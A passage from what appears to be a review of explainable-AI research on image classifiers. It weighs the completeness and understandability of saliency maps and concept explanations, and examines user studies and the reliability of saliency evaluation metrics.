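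The paper concludes that completeness matters more than soundness. It also reports that fewer people understood how the system chose artists as soundness increased. But the only low-soundness group also had high completeness, so completeness may explain that pattern. It is safer to compare groups that differ in only one respect. Raising completeness from low to high made a large difference when soundness was high. Raising soundness when completeness was high also seems to have helped, though less.

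More information did not discourage people. The researchers asked participants to rate whether learning about the system was worth the time, then subtracted their ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration. The resulting score was highest in the group with low soundness and high completeness, at more than three times the score in the two groups with less complete explanations. Soundness caused more difficulty, as people in the two high-soundness groups expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail more than twice as often as the others.

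The oversimplified explanations did not persuade people either. The three lowest trust scores came from people whose sheets explained each song by a single feature, and one of them could not see why loudness kept coming up. Herman's warning may apply more to simplifications whose faults are harder to notice.

Each group had only four or five people, so these results can only suggest what might be true more generally. The mental-model score also partly reflected what participants had read, because only the high-completeness groups received the overview of the process that the researchers later asked about. The study is good evidence that people can absorb a fuller explanation, but it did not test whether they could predict what the system would recommend next.

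Little of this applies directly to images. The extra information came in words and diagrams about named features, and included an overview of how the whole system worked. A saliency map cannot include such an overview and can usually become more complete only by marking more pixels. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce soundness before completeness if users find that the full explanation takes too much effort. That would be risky with a saliency map, because falsely marking a dog's body can suggest an entirely wrong rule.

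### How many concepts people will accept

Concept explanations are closer to the subject of images. They describe a classifier's score for a class as a weighted sum of things that people can name:

score = Σⱼ wⱼ × aⱼ,

where aⱼ is 1 if concept *j* is in the photograph and 0 if it is not, and wⱼ is the concept's weight. In one explanation of the class "bedroom", a bed has a weight of +4.2 and a sofa has −1.3, so a photograph with both gets 2.9 from these two concepts. The full explanation has 37 concepts. Using more concepts can make the sum agree with the classifier more often, but it also gives people a longer list to read.

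Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how people cope with such lists. They gave 125 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers either explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts or ten example images for each class. Participants with concept explanations marked which concepts they saw in each of ten photographs, and everyone guessed which of four scene classes the classifier had predicted.

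| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per photograph | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Share of the concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | not applicable |
| Accuracy at predicting the classifier | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

The time more than doubled, and people missed a larger share of the concepts, but prediction accuracy hardly changed. For the concept groups, accuracy comes from adding up the weights of the concepts people had marked and taking the class with the highest total. It measures how recognition errors affect the sum rather than how well people understood the classifier, so the stable accuracy doesn't show that people understood the classifier equally well.

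The experiment also could not measure the main benefit of a longer explanation, because the researchers used only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the classifier when the concept labels were correct. An explanation with 32 concepts might agree with the classifier on many more photographs than one with eight. The results include the extra time the longer explanation took but not this possible advantage.

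In the second part of the study, participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the classifier's predictions, and picked the one they preferred. Of the participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend fewer than 32 concepts. Most people were evidently willing to read more than the shortest list if the explanation matched the classifier more often, and some wrote that they had weighed the gain from each increase in length. But the recommendation is based on the preferences of lay people, and the researchers expect that a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list.

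### Copying the classifier with simpler concepts

A follow-up paper, *UFO* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023), keeps the number of concepts fixed and varies how the explanation records them. It treats a yes-or-no value, such as "bed present", as the most understandable, a probability, such as 0.74, as less so, and an unrestricted number as the least. It also varies whether the explanation is meant to match all of the classifier's outputs or only its top class.

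The table shows the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the classifier's, so lower numbers mean that the explanation matches the classifier more closely. The classifiers sorted scenes either into indoor and outdoor or into 16 groups.

| Concepts recorded as | Two classes, all outputs | 16 groups, all outputs | Two classes, top class only | 16 groups, top class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
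| Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 | 7.13 | 12.59 |
| Probability | 6.79 | 2.54 | 5.00 | 7.81 |
| Any number | 0.93 | 1.26 | 15.08 | 9.81 |

The paper concludes that faithfulness falls as understandability rises. When the explanation is designed to match all the outputs, unrestricted numbers give the closest match, and the same was true for a third classifier with finer scene classes. But only one column of the table follows the claimed order throughout, and in the third column unrestricted numbers do worst. The two right-hand columns are weaker evidence either way, because those explanations were not designed to match the full outputs.

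Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that an unrestricted number labelled "bed" may carry other information, perhaps about concepts with no label. The closer copy may then come from information that no reader could get from the word "bed". The rating of the three formats by understandability is also an assumption, which the paper does not test with people.

The results in *UFO* raise a difficulty for the idea of a single curve, because changing the settings usually replaced most of the important concepts instead of adding detail to the simpler explanation. When the explanation was fitted to all the outputs for "bedroom", the top three concepts were bed, building and pillow with yes-or-no values, and wardrobe, pitcher and flag with unrestricted numbers. Between any two settings, the ten most important concepts for a class typically had only one or two in common, so a reader who moved from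 the simple explanation to the fuller one would have to start again.

### Several explanations of one photograph

The most direct evidence about images comes from *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), which divides a photograph into 49 patches and searches for small sets of patches that are each enough for a confident classification. In 80% of ImageNet photographs, ten patches or fewer were enough. The paper reports an average of about two non-overlapping sets per photograph, but its more detailed count shows only one set in 79% to 87% of photographs, depending on the search method. Redundant evidence, in the sense of non-overlapping sets that are each sufficient, may therefore exist in only a minority of images.

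The paper presents up to three of these sets in a diagram called a structured attention graph. Below each set, the graph shows how the classifier's confidence changes as patches are removed one by one. The graph would start from two separate sets for the dog classifier that needs either a head or a tail, and from one set containing both parts for the classifier that needs both. Integrated Gradients gives the same map for both classifiers, so here the more complete explanation removes an ambiguity.

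In the main test, sixty engineering students each used one of three explanations: the graph, Grad-CAM or I-GOS, another saliency method. For each of ten photographs, they saw two partly hidden versions and chose the one for which the classifier would be more confident in its original class. Students with the graph averaged 8.6 correct answers out of 10, compared with 5.4 for I-GOS, 5.3 for Grad-CAM and 5 expected from guessing. Only the graph group was more confident when right than when wrong. A later summary, *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), reports accuracy of 57% without an explanation and 86% with the graph, and says the single heatmaps made no significant difference.

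The graph took more time and effort to read but led to much better predictions. The amount of information alone does not explain this result. Another 20 students, who saw only the graph's starting sets, scored significantly lower than those who used the full version. A further 20 saw the whole graph but could not click on an answer to highlight the matching parts. They also did worse than those who used the full version, though better than the heatmap groups.

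The test suited the graph unusually well because the students answered questions about hidden parts of the same photograph, and the graph shows confidence scores for other partly hidden versions of it. Unlike participants in Colin and colleagues' experiment, the students did not have to predict the classifier's answer to a new photograph, so the result does not show whether they had learned a more general rule.

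### When the conflict disappears

Additive completeness need not make a saliency map harder to understand, because rescaling the map to the right total can leave the coloured picture unchanged. Coverage completeness might, because marking all the evidence may mean marking more of the image.

How much harder a more complete explanation is to understand depends on what it has to account for. A list of weights covers every decision the network could make, whereas a saliency map covers only one. Kelly and Chockler could often reproduce a label from a small part of the image, and a map of that size is easy to understand. Reproducing the exact confidence required more than half the image on average, so completeness and understandability conflict again if the reader wants to know why the classifier was 60% sure rather than 80%.

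Completeness and understandability also conflict less when the classifier's behaviour is simple. If a classifier calls every canine in the snow a husky, one short sentence describes nearly everything it does. When the behaviour is slightly more complicated, a more general explanation can still be short. For the dog classifier, the rule "a head is enough" misses the photographs that show only a tail, while "a head or a tail is enough" covers those too and is only three words longer. A map of a single photograph cannot express "or", so some of the apparent trade-off comes from the format.

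A better format can sometimes add information without making an explanation much longer. For tabular data, *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations that give a range of values for each important feature instead of a single value. These explanations improved people's understanding compared with no explanation, but the paper cautions that explanations don't necessarily enable people to reproduce the AI's decisions.

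### Giving the information in stages or pairs

Starting with a simple explanation and adding detail later can also ease the conflict. Kulesza and colleagues suggest letting users move from a concrete explanation of one song to an abstract account of the system when they want it. But users may stop at the simple version and guess the rest.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured this risk with 200 people and four kinds of explanation of medical risk predictions. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open, and could answer "cannot infer" to either. A plot of how the prediction changes with two features was the easiest to understand. People who saw it judged the settled statement correctly 85% of the time, followed by 68% for feature importance, while counterfactuals reached only 53%. People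 with counterfactuals were the most likely to recognise that a statement was left open, but they did so only 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three answers. People with the two most readable explanations did significantly worse at this. Those who misread an explanation also tended to be overconfident.

Saliency maps probably invite the same mistake, as with the easily read map that marks only the dog's head.

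Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing each explanation with another that corrects its likely misreadings. The partner should add something new, offer a broader or closer view, avoid repetition, and share enough context for the reader to connect the two. If H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in the second explanation and I(X; Y) is the amount it shares with the first, the gain from adding it is

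IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y).

The gain is largest when the two explanations share nothing, but the paper advises against such pairs because readers would struggle to combine them. In its example, feature scores show that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted risk of heart attack, and a counterfactual shows that small changes in blood pressure and exercise would lower that risk. Either explanation alone could mislead a patient about what matters or what to do. The paper does not give an exact way to compute H, so the formula is more a guide to choosing pairs than a measurement. The paper leaves tests with people to future work.

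Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) reported those tests in *Explanation Navigator*. They first interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. Showing three explanations side by side did not reliably correct misreadings, because people tended to keep to a favourite explanation and use the others to confirm what they already believed. The researchers then built a chat assistant that tells users why the current explanation cannot answer their question, then shows one that can.

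In an online experiment with 316 people, some saw only an explanation, some could also ask an assistant that stated its limits, and some used the full assistant. The explanations were either feature importance scores or curves showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies. Everyone then answered questions about new cases without the assistant.

| | Explanation only | Limits stated | Limits stated and second explanation shown |
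|---|---|---|---|
| Importance scores: correct on questions they could answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Importance scores: recognised questions they could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curves: recognised questions they could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Average time for the whole study | 10.1 min | 15.7 min | 16.2 min |

People took about six minutes longer with the extra information, but their understanding improved. Their ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly, so the ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement. People also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

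The evidence that a second explanation does not work without a statement of limits comes only from the nine interviews, because the online experiment did not test that condition. The experiment also used credit data rather than images. In a version for saliency maps, readers might first be told that a map shows where evidence lies but not whether each part is needed, and then see the classifier's answer with the head hidden, the tail hidden, and both hidden.

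## Whether these are the right criteria

Some researchers doubt that completeness is a sensible criterion for saliency maps, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Others would keep both criteria and add more, and a third group would judge a map only by whether it helps someone do a task. All but the third group also need scores that are consistent, and the existing ones often aren't.

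### Maps as abstractions

Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Faithfulness*, argue that a complete and accurate account of the classifier is not a productive goal for a saliency map. They compare maps with test accuracy, which leaves out most of what a classifier does but is still useful, and which people can combine with other measures when they need to know more. On this view, a map is an abstraction that gives up information in exchange for simplicity, and users should choose a method by what it keeps. The paper proposes nine dimensions for making the choice:

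| Dimension | What it asks about a method |
|---|---|
| Determinism | Do two runs give the same map? |
| Hyperparameter dependence | How much do the user's settings, such as the baseline, affect the map? |
| Model agnosticism | Does the method work without access to the inside of the classifier? |
| Computational efficiency | How long does a map take? |
| Input sensitivity | Does the map change when a change to the image matters to the classifier? |
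| Model sensitivity | Does the map change when the classifier's parameters change? |
| Minimality | How few features get a significant score? |
| Perceptual correspondence | Does the map look only as informative as the classifier's confidence warrants? |
| Semantic directness | How easily can a user grasp what the scores stand for? |

Interviews with three radiologists suggested that the best trade-off depends on the reader. Radiologists rarely meet medical technology that gives a different result on each run, so a method based on random masks might confuse them. But they are used to background noise in scans, and a very clean map could seem more certain than it is. Boggust and colleagues therefore think the noisy plain gradient might suit radiologists better than LIME. Their view contradicts the usual assumption behind complexity scores, that fewer marked pixels are better, but the interviews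 did not test whether noisy maps led to better decisions.

The argument counts against requiring a map to contain everything, but not against requiring what it contains to be true. A test accuracy of 90% is a useful abstraction only if the classifier gets 90% of the test images right. The framework partly covers this requirement, because model sensitivity and perceptual correspondence both concern whether a map misleads. In one example, the classifier is an untrained network with random parameters. The plain gradient map looks random, as it should, but Integrated Gradients with a black baseline shows a recognisable pattern because it gives near-black pixels almost no score. Its scores still add up to the change in the output, so checking additive completeness would not reveal the problem.

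Some of the dimensions are also hard to use as criteria because researchers have not agreed on how to measure them. Boggust and colleagues found few attempts to measure perceptual correspondence, which would require studies with people.

### A map as the answer to a question

What a map can safely leave out depends on what its reader wants to know. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue that a map can be judged only against a particular question. Fur texture may help explain why a classifier chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but is irrelevant to why it chose "dog" over "cat".

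Their taxonomy has two axes. The reference frame is either pointwise ("why a husky?") or contrastive ("why a husky and not a shih-tzu?"). The granularity is either a single class or a group of related classes, such as all dogs. Most existing attribution methods can answer any of these questions if the software explains a different output:

| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| Why a husky? | Husky score |
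| Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | Husky score minus shih-tzu score |
| Why a husky and not another dog? | Husky score minus the sum for the other dogs |
| Why a dog? | Sum for all dogs |
| Why a dog and not a cat? | Sum for all dogs minus the sum for all cats |

For Integrated Gradients, the map for the difference between two class scores equals the difference between the two classes' maps. Suppose the fur receives an attribution of 0.30 for both "husky" and "shih-tzu", while the eyes receive 0.20 for "husky" and 0.05 for "shih-tzu". The contrastive map, which explains the husky score minus the shih-tzu score, gives the fur 0 and the eyes 0.15. Both the ordinary and the contrastive map satisfy additive completeness, but for different outputs, so "complete" means little unless we specify which output the map explains.

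Elisha and colleagues propose a masking score for each of the last four questions. Each score blacks out the top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and takes the area under the resulting curve. They tested five methods on convolutional networks and five on transformers, with one method, Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), in both groups. IIA extends Integrated Gradients to several layers inside the network. The results for a ResNet-50 on PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, were:

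| Method | Class against class | Class against group | Group | Group against group | Ordinary deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIA | 25.45 | 5.23 | 46.48 | 36.35 | 11.35 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.79 | 4.65 | 42.14 | 32.97 | 14.62 |
| Score-CAM | 22.16 | 4.39 | 40.12 | 32.03 | 14.45 |
| SHAP | 16.38 | 3.41 | 32.27 | 27.00 | 20.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.76 | 2.79 | 27.59 | 23.22 | 18.33 |

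IIA came first on all four new scores for every network and image collection. Three of the paper's four authors helped develop IIA. When it came third on an older contrastive score, the paper took this as a sign that the older score was faulty. That reasoning is risky when the aim is to find the best method.

The idea behind the taxonomy deserves stronger support than these results give it. All four new scores rank the five methods in the same order, and ordinary deletion gives the same ranking except that two pairs of adjacent methods are swapped. In this comparison, asking a more specific question hardly affected the choice of method. A more direct test would score the ordinary husky map and the contrastive map on the same contrastive question, to see how much a reader loses by using the wrong one.

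The scores themselves need care too. The class-against-class score removes the pixels that favour the runner-up and measures how far the predicted class stays ahead, but removing a patch of blank wall would also leave it ahead. The group score is the average fall in probability over the classes in a group:

group score = area under (1/|G|) × Σₖ [ fₖ(x) − fₖ(x_α) ],

where G is the group and x_α is the photograph with a share α of its pixels blacked out. Every group has at least five classes and their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so the average fall cannot exceed 0.20. The published group scores range from about 26 to 47. If they are percentages, as they seem to be, the software must have computed something else, perhaps a sum. The paper also concludes that groups are easier to explain than single classes because the group scores are higher, but scores from different formulas are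 not comparable in this way.

### Adding stability and contrastivity

A map might be complete and easy to read, yet change completely when the photograph changes by an amount nobody can see. For this reason many researchers add stability to the list. Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues (2023), in *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods*, start from a common measure. With s(x) for the map of photograph *x*, and x′ for any slightly altered version,

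instability = max ‖s(x) − s(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖.

A constant map gets a perfect score of 0, so Fake-CAM, a useless method that marks nearly the whole image, came first in a test on 50 photographs.

An accurate map should change when the classifier's behaviour changes, so Xu-Darme and colleagues use each map as the weights of a linear model and check whether the models for images *x* and *x′* predict the same output halfway between them. Fake-CAM came last on this test, scoring 3.70 against 0.00 for the plain gradient (lower is better). But the test favours the plain gradient, which is by definition the best linear description of how the output responds to tiny changes, whereas RISE maps were never meant to supply such weights.

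They also compared the maps with records of where people looked in each photograph. A simple blob in the centre had a correlation of 0.35 with people's gaze, compared with 0.28 for Grad-CAM. Across the seven genuine methods, scores for agreement with human gaze mostly correlated negatively with scores for correctness. Adding criteria can therefore leave a user with no method that does well on all of them.

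Contrastivity, which FunnyBirds also measures, is how well a map distinguishes one class from another. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) tests it with mosaics of four photographs, two from the class being explained and two from other classes. Positive scores should fall on the first two and negative scores on the others. Suppose a map for "tabby" puts 60 positive points on the cats, and 20 positive and 15 negative points on the cars. Precision is the share of positive points that fall on the cats, 60/80 = 0.75. Specificity is the share of points on the cars that are negative, 15/35 ≈ 0.43.

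No method did well on every such score. B-cos networks had high precision but a specificity near zero because their maps contain hardly any negative scores. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map marking a single pixel in the right photograph would score perfectly. Contrastivity can detect a map that marks the same edges for every class, but it cannot replace a test of whether the map left out evidence.

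### Success at a task

Another option is to judge saliency maps by whether they help people do something, such as find a fault in a classifier, rather than by the maps' properties. One advantage is that the tester can plant the fault and so know the right answer without knowing the correct map.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on artificial signals in the training images, then tested whether explanations would reveal the signal to a user who did not know what it was. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a classifier relied on a spurious signal when it did not.

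This result is serious because developers most need help when they don't know what the fault is. Someone who already suspects a particular signal, such as the cross on the X-rays, can test the classifier for it directly. The false alarms matter just as much, because a method that flagged 90 of 100 faulty classifiers would be of little use if it also flagged 80 of 100 sound ones.

However, task success has limits as the only criterion. The result applies to one kind of fault and one kind of user. A map may well expose a cross, which has a distinctive location, but it can hardly expose blur, which does not. A missed fault, like a wrong prediction, can also result from either a bad map or a misreading of the map, so completeness and understandability can still help diagnose the failure if researchers can measure them.

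### Whether the scores are consistent

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to test the metrics used to judge saliency maps. They used a network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, all 10,000 test images, four attribution methods, and an edge detector that ignores the network. They scored the maps in three ways. One deletes the most important pixels first, as in an ordinary deletion test. Another deletes the least important pixels first, so the output should stay high if the map is good. The third removes single pixels and correlates the change in output with each pixel's score.

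To see whether a metric ranks the methods the same way on every image, they used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between human raters:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Identical rankings give 1 and random rankings give 0. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the values for the two deletion tests after 100 pixels, about a tenth of the image, and for the single-pixel test:

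| Metric | Average-colour fill | Random-colour fill | Average-colour fill, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Least important first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Single pixels | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Even the highest value is well below 0.65. The averages over all the images were very precise, but the two deletion orders produced opposite rankings. The edge detector, which explains nothing about the classifier, was among the best when the least important pixels were deleted first. Tomsett and colleagues suggest that this happens because edge-like maps give low scores to large areas of plain colour, and filling these areas with the average colour removes little information. They present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, since they tested only one network.

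Fresz and colleagues got better results with their mosaics. For precision on a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 when the mosaics mixed cats with sports cars and 0.71 across all the ImageNet classes. On VGG11, a smaller network, it stayed below 0.6. Part of the improvement may come from the choice of methods. Alpha rises when one method is obviously different from the rest, as the edge detector was in the earlier study, and the B-cos maps in this study came from a different network.

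A useful check on a metric is to score maps whose quality is already known. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummy methods: random scores, an edge detector and a fixed blob in the centre. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three dummies low. Two deletion-type metrics ranked random maps highly on a ResNet-50, probably because scattered black pixels disrupt a classifier quickly wherever they fall. Another metric ranked the central blob best or worst depending on the dataset.

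The dummies also revealed flaws in other families of metrics. Random maps did well on a test that scrambles the network's parameters and checks whether the map changes, since a random map always changes. The fixed blob did well on stability because it never changes.

Stassin and colleagues measured agreement between metrics with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of methods that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Entropy and sparseness agreed almost perfectly, with values from 0.94 to 1.0, but no two faithfulness metrics agreed significantly in all three combinations of network and dataset. LATEC had found a similar contrast.

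The newest comparison, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, covers more kinds of network. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues tested 11 methods on a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP (a model trained to match images with text). They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images. Three metrics measured faithfulness, two measured what the paper calls localisation, and one measured robustness.

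The three groups ranked the methods differently. On the transformer, Grad-CAM and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients tied with an average rank of 3.33, but Grad-CAM's maps were nearly three times as sensitive to small changes (0.40 against 0.15). This difference has little effect on the average because robustness supplies only one of the six ranks. The rankings also depended on the network and the type of image. With the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had an average rank of 2.67 on ImageNet and 7.78 on CT scans. On the medical images, Occlusion ranked first overall for CLIP and Grad-CAM ranked first for the ordinary transformer, although the two networks have the same basic design.

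The two "localisation" metrics restore the highest-scoring regions of a blurred image and track the classifier's confidence or correctness, so they are closely related to insertion. Their name is misleading because neither compares the map with an outline of the object. Their disagreement with the faithfulness scores is therefore partly a disagreement between masking tests.

### Telling different properties from noise

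Two metrics can give conflicting results because they measure different properties or because the scores from at least one of them are largely random. If they measure different properties, the user should decide which property matters. If the scores are largely random, the user should find a better metric or average over more images.

A standard formula from the theory of psychological testing separates the two cases. If R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of two metrics, meaning the share of the variation in each that would recur on a repeated measurement, then

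observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

Suppose two metrics have a correlation of 0.2. If both have a reliability of 0.4, the properties they measure have a correlation of 0.5, and noise hides much of the relationship. If both have a reliability of 0.9, the properties' correlation is only about 0.22, and the metrics do measure different things.

In *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024) show how to estimate the noise in a metric that involves chance. Their example, Sensitivity-n, removes 100 random sets of *n* pixels and correlates the fall in the classifier's output with the total score of each set. It loosely tests whether scores add up over parts of the image. A large photograph has so many possible sets that two runs can give quite different results. They ran the test 100 times on each of 256 images and compared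 the variation between runs with the total variation. Removing whole segments of the image instead of scattered pixels gave a much clearer signal on large photographs.

Deletion with a black fill gives the same score every time, so repeating the measurement cannot reveal noise. One can instead change a detail that should not matter, such as the fill, and check whether the scores still agree. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 between deletion scores with different fills, but generally low correlations between different metrics. Deletion therefore measures something consistently, and noise alone is unlikely to explain why other metrics disagree with it. Insertion was less consistent, with a correlation of 0.54 between a constant and a random fill. These correlations compare scores image by image for the same method, so they do not contradict the finding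 by Picard and colleagues that changing the fill can change how methods rank.

A low alpha is ambiguous for a similar reason. The metric may be noisy, or Grad-CAM may really be better on some photographs and SHAP on others. Gevaert and colleagues recommend reporting how often one method beats another. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, beat DeepLIFT, which needs less computation, on 60% to 80% of images by most metrics, but it lost on most images of handwritten digits. If a method wins on 60% of images, an average over thousands will reliably rank it first, even though it is the worse choice for the other 40%.

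In the mosaic results, the scores seem to disagree because they measure different properties. Several of them ranked methods fairly consistently from one image to the next, but the rankings differed between scores. Precision and specificity can disagree without either being noisy, because precision ignores negative importance and specificity depends on it.

A metric can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always favoured edge detectors, for example, would have a high alpha. Testing a metric therefore requires dummy maps and planted evidence as well as repeated measurements. A metric that cannot rank a genuine explanation above random scores is a poor guide to completeness.

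### What a reporting checklist asks for

Some disagreements between saliency maps come from choices that papers do not mention. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores. They reason that every method depends on assumptions, so a heatmap means little unless those assumptions are stated. In support, they cite a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues as a limit on all attribution methods, but it applies only to those that are complete and linear. The case for reporting assumptions doesn't depend on that theorem.

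The checklist asks authors to state the choices that define their scores. The survey groups these into five kinds, though not every method involves all five:

| Choice | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP may replace a hidden pixel with a reference value or infer it from the visible ones |
| Reference | What is the image compared with? | A black or blurred baseline for Integrated Gradients |
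| Path | Which images lie between the baseline and the photograph? | A straight fade or gradual deblurring |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered images does the method try? | The random masks in RISE |
| Conservation rule | What quantity does the method pass back through the network? | The class score in layer-wise relevance propagation |

The choice of value function alone can change which pixels appear to matter. Suppose two pixels are both bright in half of all images and both dark in the other half. The classifier outputs 1 when the first pixel is bright and 0 when it is dark, and ignores the second. In the photograph being explained, both are bright. If the software fills in a hidden pixel without regard to the other, the Shapley values are 0.5 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. If it infers the hidden pixel from the visible one, seeing either pixel is enough to know the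 output, so each gets 0.25. Both pairs of scores add up to 0.5, which is the output minus its average, so both are complete.

Sarpong and Commey want authors to report the assumptions behind interpreting a saliency map as well as those behind calculating it. In this example, an author who reports 0.25 for the second pixel would need to explain that the score reflects the information the pixel carries about the classifier's output, and that changing this pixel alone would not change that output.
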